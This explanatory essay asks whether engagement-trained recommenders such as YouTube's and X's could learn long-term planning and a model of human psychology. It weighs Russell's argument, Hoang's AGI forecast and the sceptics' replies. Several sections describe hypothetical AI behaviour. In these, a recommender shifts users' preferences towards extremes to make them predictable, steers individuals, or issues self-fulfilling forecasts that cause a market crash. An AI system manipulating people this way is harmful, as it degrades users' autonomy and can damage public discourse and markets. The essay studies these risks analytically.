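# Could engagement-optimising recommender systems learn long-term planning and a model of human psychology?

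## How engagement-optimising recommenders work and what the question asks

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, such as the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in a Facebook or X feed, or the films at the top of Netflix. Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted them later, mostly in the 2010s, as Arvind Narayanan recounts in an explainer for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nearly all social media recommenders now primarily aim to rank the available items by how likely the person is to engage with them. Engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time or return visits.

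Companies also want advertising revenue and users who stay for years. But an algorithm can't use either goal to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace the effect of that single choice on next year's revenue. The company can measure engagement every time, by recording whether the person clicked and how long they watched.

How much a person watches depends on their tastes, moods and habits, so a recommender that could predict and shift these might gain more engagement than one that only served them. Some writers on AI have asked whether training for engagement could teach a recommender to do this without anyone designing it to, by learning a model of human psychology and using it to plan far ahead.

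### One recommendation, start to finish

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough search then narrows millions or billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Because the user is waiting, a slower ranking model scores only these candidates. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

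The ranking model usually predicts several kinds of response to an item separately, and a formula combines the predictions. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the common form as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is a predicted behaviour and each w is a weight that engineers tune. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026 (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, X's model makes about sixty predictions for every post. A like carried a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234.

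These weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying to it and a one-in-10,000 chance of reporting it, the terms are 0.02, 0.02 and −0.0234, so the report term cancels more than half of the other two combined. X then reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, a third to 43.75%, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow to 75%.

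The weights sit in a configuration file, outside the trained model, and X keeps changing them. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the early December 2026 release, lists the weight for a like as 0.708 and reports that the penalty for a "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The company's current choice of weights therefore partly determines what the recommender optimises.

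The person's response then becomes training data. The YouTube system that Wu and colleagues describe trains continuously on the past few days of user behaviour. A recommender collects data only on what it has shown, so this system occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list to learn about items it would otherwise have passed over. There is also a slower feedback loop outside training. Cristos Goodrow, the Google vice-president who ran search and discovery at YouTube, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that almost every change first goes through an A/B test, a randomised experiment that compares two versions of a product on different groups of users. The tests run from a week to several months and track hundreds of measures.

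### YouTube's design of 2016

A past version of YouTube's recommender shows how narrow the training target can be. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes two neural networks, one that finds candidate videos and another that then ranks them. According to a research blog's summary, The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the first network used a person's watch history, searches, location and demographic details to learn to predict the next video that the person watched. The ranking network used hundreds of features to predict expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one appearance of a video among someone's recommendations. Before 2012, YouTube had ranked videos by the chance of a click, which favoured misleading thumbnails on videos that people soon abandoned.

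The ranking network learned to predict whether a person would click, with each click weighted by the minutes watched and each impression without a click given a weight of one. Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and four people click and watch 20 minutes in total. The network learns odds of 20 to 96, or about 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per impression because most impressions don't lead to a click. Engineers kept tuning the final objective with live A/B tests, but it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, according to the passage quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). This average includes only the minutes that follow from the impression being ranked.

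Current designs predict many more responses, including the rating a viewer would give in a survey the next day. Some, such as YouTube's *PLUM* (2025) and X's Grok-based ranker, use language models, and some train on longer-term goals.

### What the training rewards

The 2016 ranker was trained by supervised prediction, which adjusts a model to match what people did in logged examples. This training rewards accuracy, not making people watch more, so a model that correctly predicted that a viewer would watch nothing would get a perfect score. The platform favours engagement afterwards, when it sorts items by the predictions and puts the highest first.

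A contextual bandit chooses an item, receives a reward based on the user's response, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns knowledge about a user into a choice of items. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a player tries to learn which machine pays best; the "context" is whatever the system knows about the user. Sometimes it is worth trying an uncertain item to learn from the response. But a bandit treats each choice as a separate round, and its objective doesn't include how today's video affects the person who comes back tomorrow. JOPR found an optional bandit of this sort in X's code, switched off by default, for trying out posts that few people have seen.

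Reinforcement learning trains a recommender to maximise the sum of users' responses over many steps. A recommendation that does badly now can therefore be worth making if it leads to better responses later. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* and found that practical recommenders were largely myopic, meaning they were trained only on the immediate response to the current recommendation.

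A system that adds up rewards over time needs some rule for weighing later ones against present ones. The usual rule is a discount factor, g, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step. Training then maximises

r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. With g at 0 the system is myopic. For any g below 1 the weights 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1−g), and this serves as a rough horizon: 10 steps when g is 0.9, 100 steps when it is 0.99. The horizon is no cut-off, since at 0.9 a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its value. Nor does it translate directly into time. A hundred steps might be an evening of short clips, or more than three months if each step is a day.

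Suppose video A gets 5 minutes of watching now and has no later effect, while video B gets 3 minutes now and adds half a minute to every later video. With a discount factor of g per video, the value of B is 3 + 0.5(g + g² + g³ + …), which equals 3 + 0.5g/(1−g). This exceeds A's value of 5 only if g is greater than 0.8.

| Discount factor | Rough horizon, in videos | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
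| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a small lasting effect on the viewer is worth ten times as much as a large immediate one. A system that chooses B is a long-horizon optimiser, because it gives up reward now to gain more later. The calculation is the same whatever the reason B adds its half-minute. B might be the first episode of a good series, or a tutorial that makes later tutorials easier to follow. It might reveal the viewer's interests, so that the recommender chooses better from then on. It might also leave the viewer more anxious or more partisan, and keener to watch similar videos.

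Choosing B does not require planning either, if planning means comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted outcomes before acting. Ie and colleagues use a standard method in which the system keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each choice in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus g times the estimated value of the next choice. If people who watch B go on to watch more, its estimate for B rises gradually over many updates. When the system later picks B, it compares the stored estimates for A and B without working through what the viewer will do next week.

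### What counts as a model of the user

"The algorithm knows you" can mean at least three things, and they make very different demands on a system.

The least demanding is a record of correlations between users and items. Goodrow described YouTube's early method, collaborative filtering, as a map in which two videos lie close together if the same people tend to watch them close together. The map sorted videos by language although nobody had given the software information about languages. Goodrow also recalled a researcher, originally from Turkey, who was sure that YouTube must fail bilingual viewers. She searched for an academic topic and got further suggestions in English, then searched for a baklava recipe and, to her disbelief, got them in Turkish. This happened because Turkish cooking videos lay near each other on the map, which had no representation of bilingual people.

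A ranking model predicts how a given person will respond to a given item in a given setting. Most base this prediction on how similar users engaged with similar posts. They can pick up age, gender or race from behaviour alone, without anyone intending it. The Knight First Amendment Institute explainer stresses that the results are still rough, since people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Platforms have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise is used mainly in app design. Engineers write very little psychology into the ranking itself, so whatever the system captures about psychology must come from patterns in the data.

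The most demanding is a causal model of how recommendations change the person. Ie and colleagues represent this as the probability that a user in one state moves to another after seeing a particular set of items. The state stands for everything relevant about the user, including interests and satisfaction. In practice the system has only a summary of past behaviour, which can change because the person has changed or merely because the record has grown longer. Only a change in what the person wants or likes is a preference shift. The value-learning method described above does not have to estimate these probabilities, so it can benefit from an effect on users without separately modelling it.

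Even a system that trains on later rewards has trouble telling cause from correlation. Wu and colleagues estimate the value of a click by comparing the reward that follows it with the reward that follows when the person leaves the page without clicking. But someone settling in for a long evening is more likely both to click and to keep watching, whatever the video, so the click may not have caused all of the difference. User features can partly correct for this, but a system could still forecast long sessions very well and be wrong about what lengthens them.

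A recommender might also predict the responses of a billion people, one at a time, without modelling how those people affect one another. In the set-up of Ie and colleagues, the state describes a single user and the catalogue of items is fixed, so video-makers cannot react to what the recommender promotes, as they constantly do on real platforms. The Knight First Amendment Institute explainer cites American politicians who became less civil after finding that uncivil posts drew more attention, and says researchers are far from fully explaining such feedback loops. It also describes a 2016 attempt to predict how often people would retweet a given tweet, in which the best model accounted for no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than one that ignored the tweet's content. Recommenders predict the behaviour of large groups more accurately than that of any one person, which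 helps them match a video to its audience. But steering public opinion would also require some representation of who influences whom and of what creators will make next.

### Five claims inside one question

The worry about recommenders that plan and manipulate combines several claims, and evidence for one often supports the others only weakly or not at all.

- The training rewards looking ahead. This concerns the objective, the discount factor and the length of a step, and an engineer with access to the code could check it. If training counts only the next few minutes, a gain next month earns the system nothing, however capable it is.
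- People can be steered. This is a claim about people, and software enters only as the means. If recommendations barely move what people want, a long-horizon optimiser has little to gain by trying. If they move it easily, a myopic recommender may shift tastes too, as a side effect.
- The system models people well enough to steer them. Good forecasts of the next click do not establish this. The system must have captured, in explicit form or buried in its value estimates, what a recommendation does to later behaviour.
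- The system plans. A recommender can favour B over A on a learned number alone, so long-horizon behaviour is not proof of planning. A system might also plan, but only across the next ten videos.
- The system becomes generally capable. Its abilities would have to reach beyond choosing items, to reasoning about institutions, say, or devising arguments of its own. A recommender could plan a year of someone's viewing with great skill and be unable to do anything else.

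## The case that a recommender could learn to plan and to change its users

The best-known version of this case comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, who argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommenders rewarded for clicks learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who works on AI safety, went much further. He thought YouTube's recommender had a high probability of reaching general intelligence within about ten years. Russell's mechanism could work in quite simple software, provided that influencing people increases its reward and it has enough trials to learn how. Hoang's forecast also requires that learning to recommend videos can produce general intelligence.

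### Russell's argument about predictable users

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and build a machine to achieve it as fully as possible. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) gives reinforcement learning as one example, with a reward function as the objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's general complaint that nobody can list and correctly weight everything that matters in such a function. The machine then has no incentive to protect whatever the designers left out.

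In the passage on social media, part of which Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* reprints, Russell applies this to click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He argues that an algorithm maximising click-through can do better by changing what people like than by simply showing them what they already like. If their new preferences make them more predictable, it can feed them items they will probably click. A recommender can thus earn its reward by changing the user's preferences, much as a Go program earns its reward by changing the board. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm gains by moving people towards the extremes.

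A recommender could get many more clicks from a viewer whose interests are predictable. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to be in the mood for any of four topics, and clicks only on a video that matches the mood. A recommender that knows these odds but can't see today's mood gets a click 25% of the time. If the viewer comes to want partisan politics on 70% of visits, the same recommender gets a click 70% of the time by always showing politics. The argument applies only to users who click predictably, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks.

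The argument mixes claims of quite different kinds:

| Step in the argument | What the claim is about |
|---|---|
| A system that maximises reward will use whatever means of raising it the system finds, including changes to its environment | Any reward-maximiser |
| If users' tastes affect the reward and the system's choices affect those tastes, changing them is one such means | Any reward-maximiser |
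| More predictable users click more, and people with extreme views are more predictable | People |
| Recommendations can move people towards extreme views | People |
| Social media recommenders maximise clicks or something close to it | Systems running in 2019 |
| These recommenders have learned to move people, and do so | Systems running in 2019 |

The claims about any reward-maximiser are hard to dispute, but they apply to a recommender only if its training counts later clicks. Changing someone's politics, for example, presumably takes many recommendations, and the extra clicks come after the change.

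Russell and his colleagues believed that the systems of 2019 met this condition. In August of that year his research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, announced a *Wired* article calling for an "FDA for algorithms", a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would organise trials of an algorithm's effects on society before a company deployed it. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), the article blamed a rise in political radicalism on news feeds that used "adaptive reinforcement learning" and on bots that amplified targeted messages. But Ie and colleagues surveyed the field that year and found that practical recommenders were largely myopic. The claim that Facebook's feed was doing what a reward-maximiser would do therefore rested on a doubtful description of the feed.

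Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, repeats the claim that these algorithms learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, and says explicitly that they do so "in pursuit of their long-term objective". Its source for this is the *Wired* article, which Russell co-wrote, so the essay adds no independent evidence. The book listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but the essay says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

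None of this requires a clever algorithm. Russell said in the book that content-selection algorithms aren't particularly intelligent, but told the New Statesman that they have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. In 2022 he still thought AI needed conceptual breakthroughs before it could do things like make decisions over long timescales. So the mechanism he had in mind for the algorithms of 2019 was trial and error across billions of people. He brings up planning only at the end of the passage, where he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

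Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) praised Russell's treatment of future AI but complained about his chapter on current misuse. According to the review, the chapter describes terrifying harms, then concedes in passing that studies don't show them happening in quite that way. The reviewer suspected that the chapter persuades readers partly because the press has already convinced them that social media algorithms radicalise people.

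### The challenge: real in principle, but swamped

A user called zdgroff also asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether there was evidence that recommenders change users' preferences. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system must do what Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that existing systems already did. They argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any benefit would be lost in noise and be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

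A very large platform could soon overcome one of these obstacles, noise, by collecting more data. Suppose people click on 5% of recommendations, and having watched a certain video raises this to 5.1%. To detect this difference with reasonable confidence, a system would need about 750,000 later recommendations to people who had seen the video and as many to people who hadn't. A platform with two billion users can collect these easily, though it must still link today's clicks to what people saw weeks ago and rule out other causes.

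The gain from serving existing tastes is harder to overcome, because more data doesn't shrink it. Suppose the best match to a viewer's present tastes gets a click 6% of the time and a taste-changing video only 4%. Showing the second video lowers the chance of a click by two percentage points now and raises it by a tenth of a point on each later recommendation. If training counts later clicks in full, the second video produces more clicks overall only if more than twenty later recommendations benefit. If the effect is permanent but training discounts the future, the discount factor per recommendation has to exceed about 0.95. A myopic system would therefore never choose the taste-changing video, but one with a long horizon might if the effect on the viewer were large and lasting enough.

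zdgroff also distinguished changing what people want from changing what they know. A recommender might introduce someone to a channel with dozens of follow-up videos, which makes the person's next clicks much easier to predict. Training could well favour that, but the person may have exactly the same tastes as before and merely have discovered another way to satisfy them. One reply called this line thin. When groups divide over abortion, do they differ in information or in preferences? The same commenter pointed to accounts of people whom television news had transformed, and thought it a small leap to suppose that a recommender could change people by leading them to such programmes.

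zdgroff answered that a news channel presumably works through long exposure. To achieve the same, a recommender would usually have to recommend such videos again and again, and each recommendation wins or loses clicks of its own. Those direct effects on the reward should be far larger than the effect of any later change in the person. If that reasoning was wrong, zdgroff added, people were substantially more vulnerable to current algorithms than they had seemed. This is a good answer to Russell's account of *why* an algorithm picks extreme videos. It doesn't show that the viewer stays the same, since a hundred videos picked for their immediate clicks could change someone just as much as a hundred picked for their later effect.

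Another commenter found an experiment in which Facebook used deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Such a system would have at least a theoretical incentive to change users' preferences if its information about users depended on those preferences. The experiment made the commenter considerably more worried, but they admitted that a myopic method might have worked equally well for Facebook.

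The discussion then got stuck on whether an algorithm could radicalise anyone "intentionally". One participant doubted that any deployed model had goals, but argued that intention doesn't matter if changing preferences is a good strategy for scoring well in training. A further reply replaced the question of intention with whether training selects one model over another because it changes users' preferences. The proposed test was to imagine that extreme political content did *not* make people's views more predictable, and to ask whether training would then select a model that showed less of it. The proposer guessed that it would select the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

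If that guess is right, a feed full of extreme videos is no evidence for Russell's mechanism, because a recommender that only pursued immediate clicks would show the same videos. A better test is content that does badly now but makes people more predictable later, since only a system that gains from changing its users would keep showing it. Researchers can't remove the link between extremity and predictability in real people, but they can in simulated ones, and some have since trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes shift.

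### Hoang's argument about YouTube

Hoang leads Tournesol, a project that collects people's comparisons of YouTube videos to build a recommender that promotes qualities such as scientific accuracy. In *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, adamShimi (2021) presented the reasoning behind the project to other AI safety researchers. Hoang thought it highly probable that, within about ten years, YouTube's algorithm would become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. adamShimi had at first dismissed the idea and still thought it less likely than Hoang did, but no longer found it so ridiculous.

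The argument starts from Google's commercial incentive to make YouTube's underlying model as good as possible, since YouTube earns more when people watch more. The model can also learn from the 500 hours of video that people upload every minute, or about 82 years of video a day, which show almost every kind of human behaviour. Google also has the money and the researchers, so if AGI requires only that somebody build and run bigger models, the YouTube team could do it. As evidence, adamShimi pointed to the trillion-parameter language model that Google had recently produced.

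These premises establish that Google had a motive and the means to build a very capable recommender, but not that training it for watch time would reward general intelligence. That would happen only if improving the recommendations kept requiring a deeper understanding of people and the world, long after the system had learned simple patterns, such as that people who watch one baking video tend to watch another.

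The strongest support for this missing premise came from language models. adamShimi had come to expect AGI sooner after seeing the GPT models, which learned to answer questions and write passable essays from the seemingly modest task of predicting the next word. Predicting what somebody will watch next might be as rich a task, since the answer can depend on mood, friends, beliefs and the news. adamShimi left open whether recommendations would keep improving with model size all the way to AGI, or would stop improving for a stretch, removing the commercial incentive to build bigger models. Others in the thread doubted that YouTube could afford such a model or would be the first to build one.

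### A predictor that makes its predictions come true

A generally intelligent recommender would still only recommend videos. adamShimi at first thought its intelligence would hardly matter, since presidents and chief executives don't consult YouTube's home page before making decisions, but reconsidered because of *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski published on the forum LessWrong in October 2019.

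In the story a company has a machine that predicts whatever people ask about and learns by correcting its errors. An intern notices that for some questions more than one answer would turn out to be right, because people react to the answer. These are self-fulfilling prophecies, which LessWrong's page on *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as prophecies that become more likely because somebody makes them. A mathematician, an economist and an engineer disagree about how the machine would choose among them.

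Suppose a machine forecasts the probability of a stock market crash, and investors react to what it announces. A forecast p is self-fulfilling if the probability of a crash is p once investors have heard it. If the machine announces 20%, investors stay calm and the chance of a crash is 20%. If it announces 95%, they sell in panic and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are correct, but they differ in expected error. If the machine is scored by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting a crash as 1 and no crash as 0, the expected error of a correct forecast is p(1−p). This is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. A machine that picked the forecast with the smaller expected error would therefore announce 95% and probably cause a crash.

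Researchers are still working on the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) credits economists with proving in 1954 that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. It also notes that a predictor scored on real events can, at least in principle, lower its error by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. Human judgment is an imperfect safeguard, because although people won't carry out a plan if its forecast looks catastrophic, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that this only favours futures that *look* good to the people reading the forecast. A bad forecast may also come true despite their judgment. For example, each investor who expects a crash is right to sell, and the selling can cause the crash.

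Demski didn't endorse any of the characters' theories, and later explained that the ending partly meant that nobody had got it right. He also stressed that ordinary learning algorithms don't choose among self-fulfilling predictions, and often cycle without reaching one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If a model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and only 20% of them die. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, then lowers the prediction. Once the prediction falls to 70%, the extra care stops, 90% die, and the prediction climbs again. But a system that somehow found the best-scoring prediction would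 settle on exactly 70%. At that prediction the patients don't get the extra care, 90% of them die, and the prediction is off by 20 points. Any higher prediction would get them the care and cut the death rate to 20%, but it would be off by more than 50 points.

adamShimi carried the story over to YouTube by suggesting that an objective of maximising the time people spend on videos could create the same kind of incentives. Recommending polarised political videos leads people to look for more of them, so the recommendation proves itself right. A recommender could also show a great many people a video predicting that a certain stock will collapse, and their selling would bring the collapse about. One suggested video is much weaker advice than an answer from a trusted oracle, but YouTube's reach makes up for this. By the company's own figures at the time, two billion people watched a billion hours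 a day, and 70% of that came from recommendations. That is about 20 minutes of recommended video per person per day.

Demski's story applies to recommenders less closely than it seems to. If a stock falls as forecast, the forecast becomes more accurate, but the fall adds nothing to watch time unless it makes people watch more. Accuracy and watch time can even conflict, since a person who has given up on YouTube is very easy to predict but watches nothing. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning also doesn't need self-fulfilling predictions. If its reward includes later watching, getting the viewer to watch more raises the reward directly. The story better fits a recommender trained as a predictor, such as YouTube's 2016 ranker. When such a system predicts that somebody will watch a video for a long time, the platform puts that video at the top of the page, which makes the person more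 likely to watch it.

### Objections in the thread

John Maxwell objected that supervised training doesn't reward a model for planning or for changing its users. Engineers score a supervised model on how well it predicts past data, which it could not have affected. If it adjusted its forecasts for their future influence, it would predict that data less accurately. adamShimi agreed that the problem belongs more to reinforcement learning, but replied that a recent paper had described a reinforcement-learning recommender tried on YouTube, which seemed good evidence that YouTube would eventually use one.

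Maxwell's objection is strongest for a model trained once on an old record. The YouTube system that Wu and colleagues describe trains continuously on the last few days of behaviour, much of which is a response to its own recommendations. If it shows someone cooking videos, the person's recent history fills with cooking, and the next version of the model predicts more cooking. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that repeated retraining can bring a model to a self-fulfilling prediction in this way, although training never rewards it for influencing anything. Which prediction this feedback loop reaches depends on where the model started and on details of the procedure, rather than on which outcome would score best.

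Picking requires something more, and Hudson lists four ways in which it could arise without anyone training for it:

- The model carries out a search of its own, by design or because it learned to, and chooses its prediction by the expected score.
- Some pressure other than gradient descent selects among models, such as competition between companies.
- A model trained only on historical data carries its habits into a setting where its predictions have effects.
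- Developers build powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

Maxwell himself didn't think the supervised version was entirely safe. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he imagines a predictor that has learned that a certain machine's forecasts always come true. The predictor revises its account of the future until the machine's forecast matches the events in that account, which produces a self-fulfilling prophecy. It can do this without recognising that it is the machine. The same result could arise if the operators ask a question, react to the answer and ask again until the answer stops changing.

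Maxwell also doubted that a recommender would ever work at the level of society. Its data can easily show that a polarising video sometimes leads a person to watch many similar ones, so recommending it can be expected to increase watch time. He thought a recommender would need a different sort of reasoning to find that polarising videos polarise the whole country, which then spends more time on YouTube. adamShimi accepted the distinction but thought a system could become dangerous by getting very good at steering individuals, even if it had no representation of society. The best video for polarising somebody may depend on what that person has watched before. A recommender could learn this one viewer at a time, building better and better models of how to influence people.

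YouTube can recommend only videos that already exist, which adamShimi considered a massive limitation until Hoang pointed out how much there is to choose from. Somebody who wants a particular sequence of images won't find it, but a request such as "someone arguing against Thomas Kuhn", the philosopher of science, probably has a close match. This reply seems strong for influencing opinion, since persuasion rarely depends on one exact video. It is weaker for the more dramatic scenarios. One commenter observed that for a rapid rise in AI capabilities, human AI researchers would probably have to use the recommendations to help them design a more general system, and it was unclear how many videos would be relevant to that.

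Another question in the thread was whether it matters that the recommender can't improve its own architecture. adamShimi answered that this depends on how one interprets the GPT models. If a larger version of GPT-3 could become generally intelligent without redesigning itself, a recommender might too. Anyone who believes that AGI requires a system to rewrite itself repeatedly would see this limit as a serious obstacle. adamShimi took the GPT models as evidence that AGI doesn't require self-rewriting, and invited counterarguments.

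### Must sceptics reject the orthogonality thesis?

In September 2021 Hoang asked people who doubted that a recommendation algorithm could become an AGI whether they rejected the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips. If such a machine is possible, the fact that recommending videos is a trivial goal is no reason to feel safe.

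Hoang gave a longer version on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as len.hoang.lnh, and argued that anyone who accepts the thesis and worries about AGI should worry about the most sophisticated maximisation algorithms. In Hoang's view these were recommenders, which had received far more money and computing power than GPT-3. Hoang later clarified that the point was narrower, namely that nobody should judge an algorithm's capabilities by the simplicity of its task.

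The argument is right in that narrower form, and language models are the obvious example. But a sceptic can accept the orthogonality thesis, because it implies only that a highly intelligent maximiser of watch time could exist, not that training a recommender would produce one. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which is planning in the full sense, but it could only play chess. The sceptics doubted that YouTube's training data and reward would push a system further than the task required.

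## The case that it will not, or that harm needs no planning

Sceptics gave several reasons for doubting Hoang's forecast that YouTube's recommender could become generally intelligent. Such a system might cost more than it earned, and it might not learn enough from watch statistics. Recommender developers also want engagement rather than general intelligence, and they keep close control of their models. Another view is that recommenders may well do harm, but that they could do it without any foresight.

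### What a cleverer recommender would cost

A commenter on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* put the price of GPT-3 in 2021 at about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The commenter expected powerful AI to need models several orders of magnitude larger, and so guessed that a powerful YouTube recommender might cost 6 cents per token. YouTubers earned about 1 to 3 cents per ad view. On those figures, a single token would cost more than an ad view earned, so the recommender would lose money.

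Someone pointed out in reply that the relevant figure is YouTube's earnings per ad, not the creators'. The commenter agreed, assumed that YouTube earned at most a few times more than creators, and restated the argument in terms of revenue growth. If computing the recommendations already costs an appreciable fraction of the revenue they bring in, a model 100 times larger would pay for itself only if revenue rose about 30-fold. The commenter thought this implausible, because for viewers to spend even ten times as much because of YouTube's ads, the ads would have to be so appealing that people would visit YouTube just to see them.

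The commenter became less confident in this argument while writing it down. GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2 and a lot better, so perhaps a recommender 100 times larger could earn 30 times as much, and a still larger one even more, all the way to AGI. The reply suggested that if advertisers pay per view, revenue might rise fairly smoothly with model quality, since better recommendations keep people watching. The commenter doubted this because advertisers pay for views that lead to purchases, so YouTube could charge much more only if people bought much more.

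The 30-fold figure depends on the share of revenue spent on computing, which nobody in the thread knew. The figure is about right if the share is a third. If the share is a thousandth, a model 100 times as expensive would cost a tenth of revenue, and YouTube would need to earn about 10% more to pay for it.

Token prices have since fallen sharply. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI lists the next version, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents per million read and 50 cents per million written. GPT-3, at 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, cost $60 per million, which is 600 times GPT-6 Luna's price for reading and 120 times its price for writing. Even GPT-6 Astra, the largest model on the same list, costs less than GPT-3 did, at $10 per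 million read and $50 per million written.

We can compare these prices with YouTube's advertising revenue per hour of viewing. *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports that this revenue rose 9% in the third quarter of 2026. It had been about $10.3 billion a year earlier, so it is now about $11.2 billion a quarter, or $122 million a day. At a billion hours of viewing a day, the figure the thread used, that is about 12 cents an hour. Suppose the recommender makes a new choice every ten minutes, each time reading 5,000 tokens about the viewer and the candidate videos and writing 100 tokens.

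| Price used | Cost of one choice | Cost per hour of viewing | Share of ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2021 | 31 cents | $1.84 | about 1,500% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.5 cents | 33 cents | about 270% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.1 cents | 6.6 cents | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.055 cents | 0.33 cents | about 3% |

This calculation is rough. People probably watch more than a billion hours a day now, which would lower the revenue per hour, and YouTube passes a large part of its ad revenue on to creators. But Google's costs may be lower than the list prices, which include OpenAI's margin, because Google runs its own models on its own chips.

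A planning system also doesn't have to plan before every video. Suppose Astra read 20,000 tokens about each viewer once a month and wrote a 2,000-token plan for a cheaper system to follow. That would cost 30 cents per viewer. With two billion viewers, YouTube's ad revenue is about $1.80 per viewer per month, so the plan would cost about a sixth of that revenue. Luna could write the plan for a third of a cent, and OpenAI has since offered 40% off Luna's price for requests that can wait eight hours.

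So cost no longer rules out a recommender with the general abilities of at least a small 2026 language model. The commenter's second point holds up better, because a platform will still buy the larger model only if it brings in more than it costs. Using Sol instead of Luna for every choice would have to raise ad revenue by about half to cover the extra cost.

### What watch statistics can teach

Another sceptic argued that a model trained on the names and origins of videos, and on statistics about who watched them, gets no reward for clever planning in the physical world until it is *already* generally intelligent. Someone who wanted to teach a system such planning would instead use curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems, where a little skill earns a little reward, and then moves on to harder ones.

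A recommender can predict some clicks better if it learns when the football season starts, and a few more if it learns which teams are rivals. But a tenth of the understanding it would need to bring about an event outside YouTube would get it no extra clicks, so training would not strengthen that partial skill.

The best reply in the Tournesol thread was that the videos contain a great deal of information about the world, which a powerful enough algorithm could use to develop a good model of it. Many videos are about YouTube, so the system could even learn about the platform it runs on. This answers the part of the objection about knowledge but not the part about planning, since a person can watch any number of chess videos without having to choose a move.

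The objection is weaker for recent recommenders built from language models, such as YouTube's PLUM, which start with knowledge of the world learned from text. The sceptic in the thread assumed that a recommender must learn everything from watch data. PLUM doesn't have to develop the abilities it gets from language-model training through intermediate stages that engagement training wouldn't reward. It may not keep or use them all, since training on engagement strengthens those that help it choose videos and may let the rest fade. X's ranker doesn't inherit such abilities, because it borrows only the design of a Grok language model and learns from records of engagement.

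The objection doesn't touch Russell's argument, which requires only a sequence of videos and training that counts later clicks.

### Who is trying to build general intelligence

The same sceptic added that the people who train YouTube's recommender aren't trying to make AGI. In the sceptic's view, they are content with surface regularities in the data, so they will stop adding resources once performance levels off. The commenter who had raised the cost argument thought this point was about as important as cost, and argued that some other well-funded company would build AGI deliberately long before YouTube's algorithm became generally intelligent.

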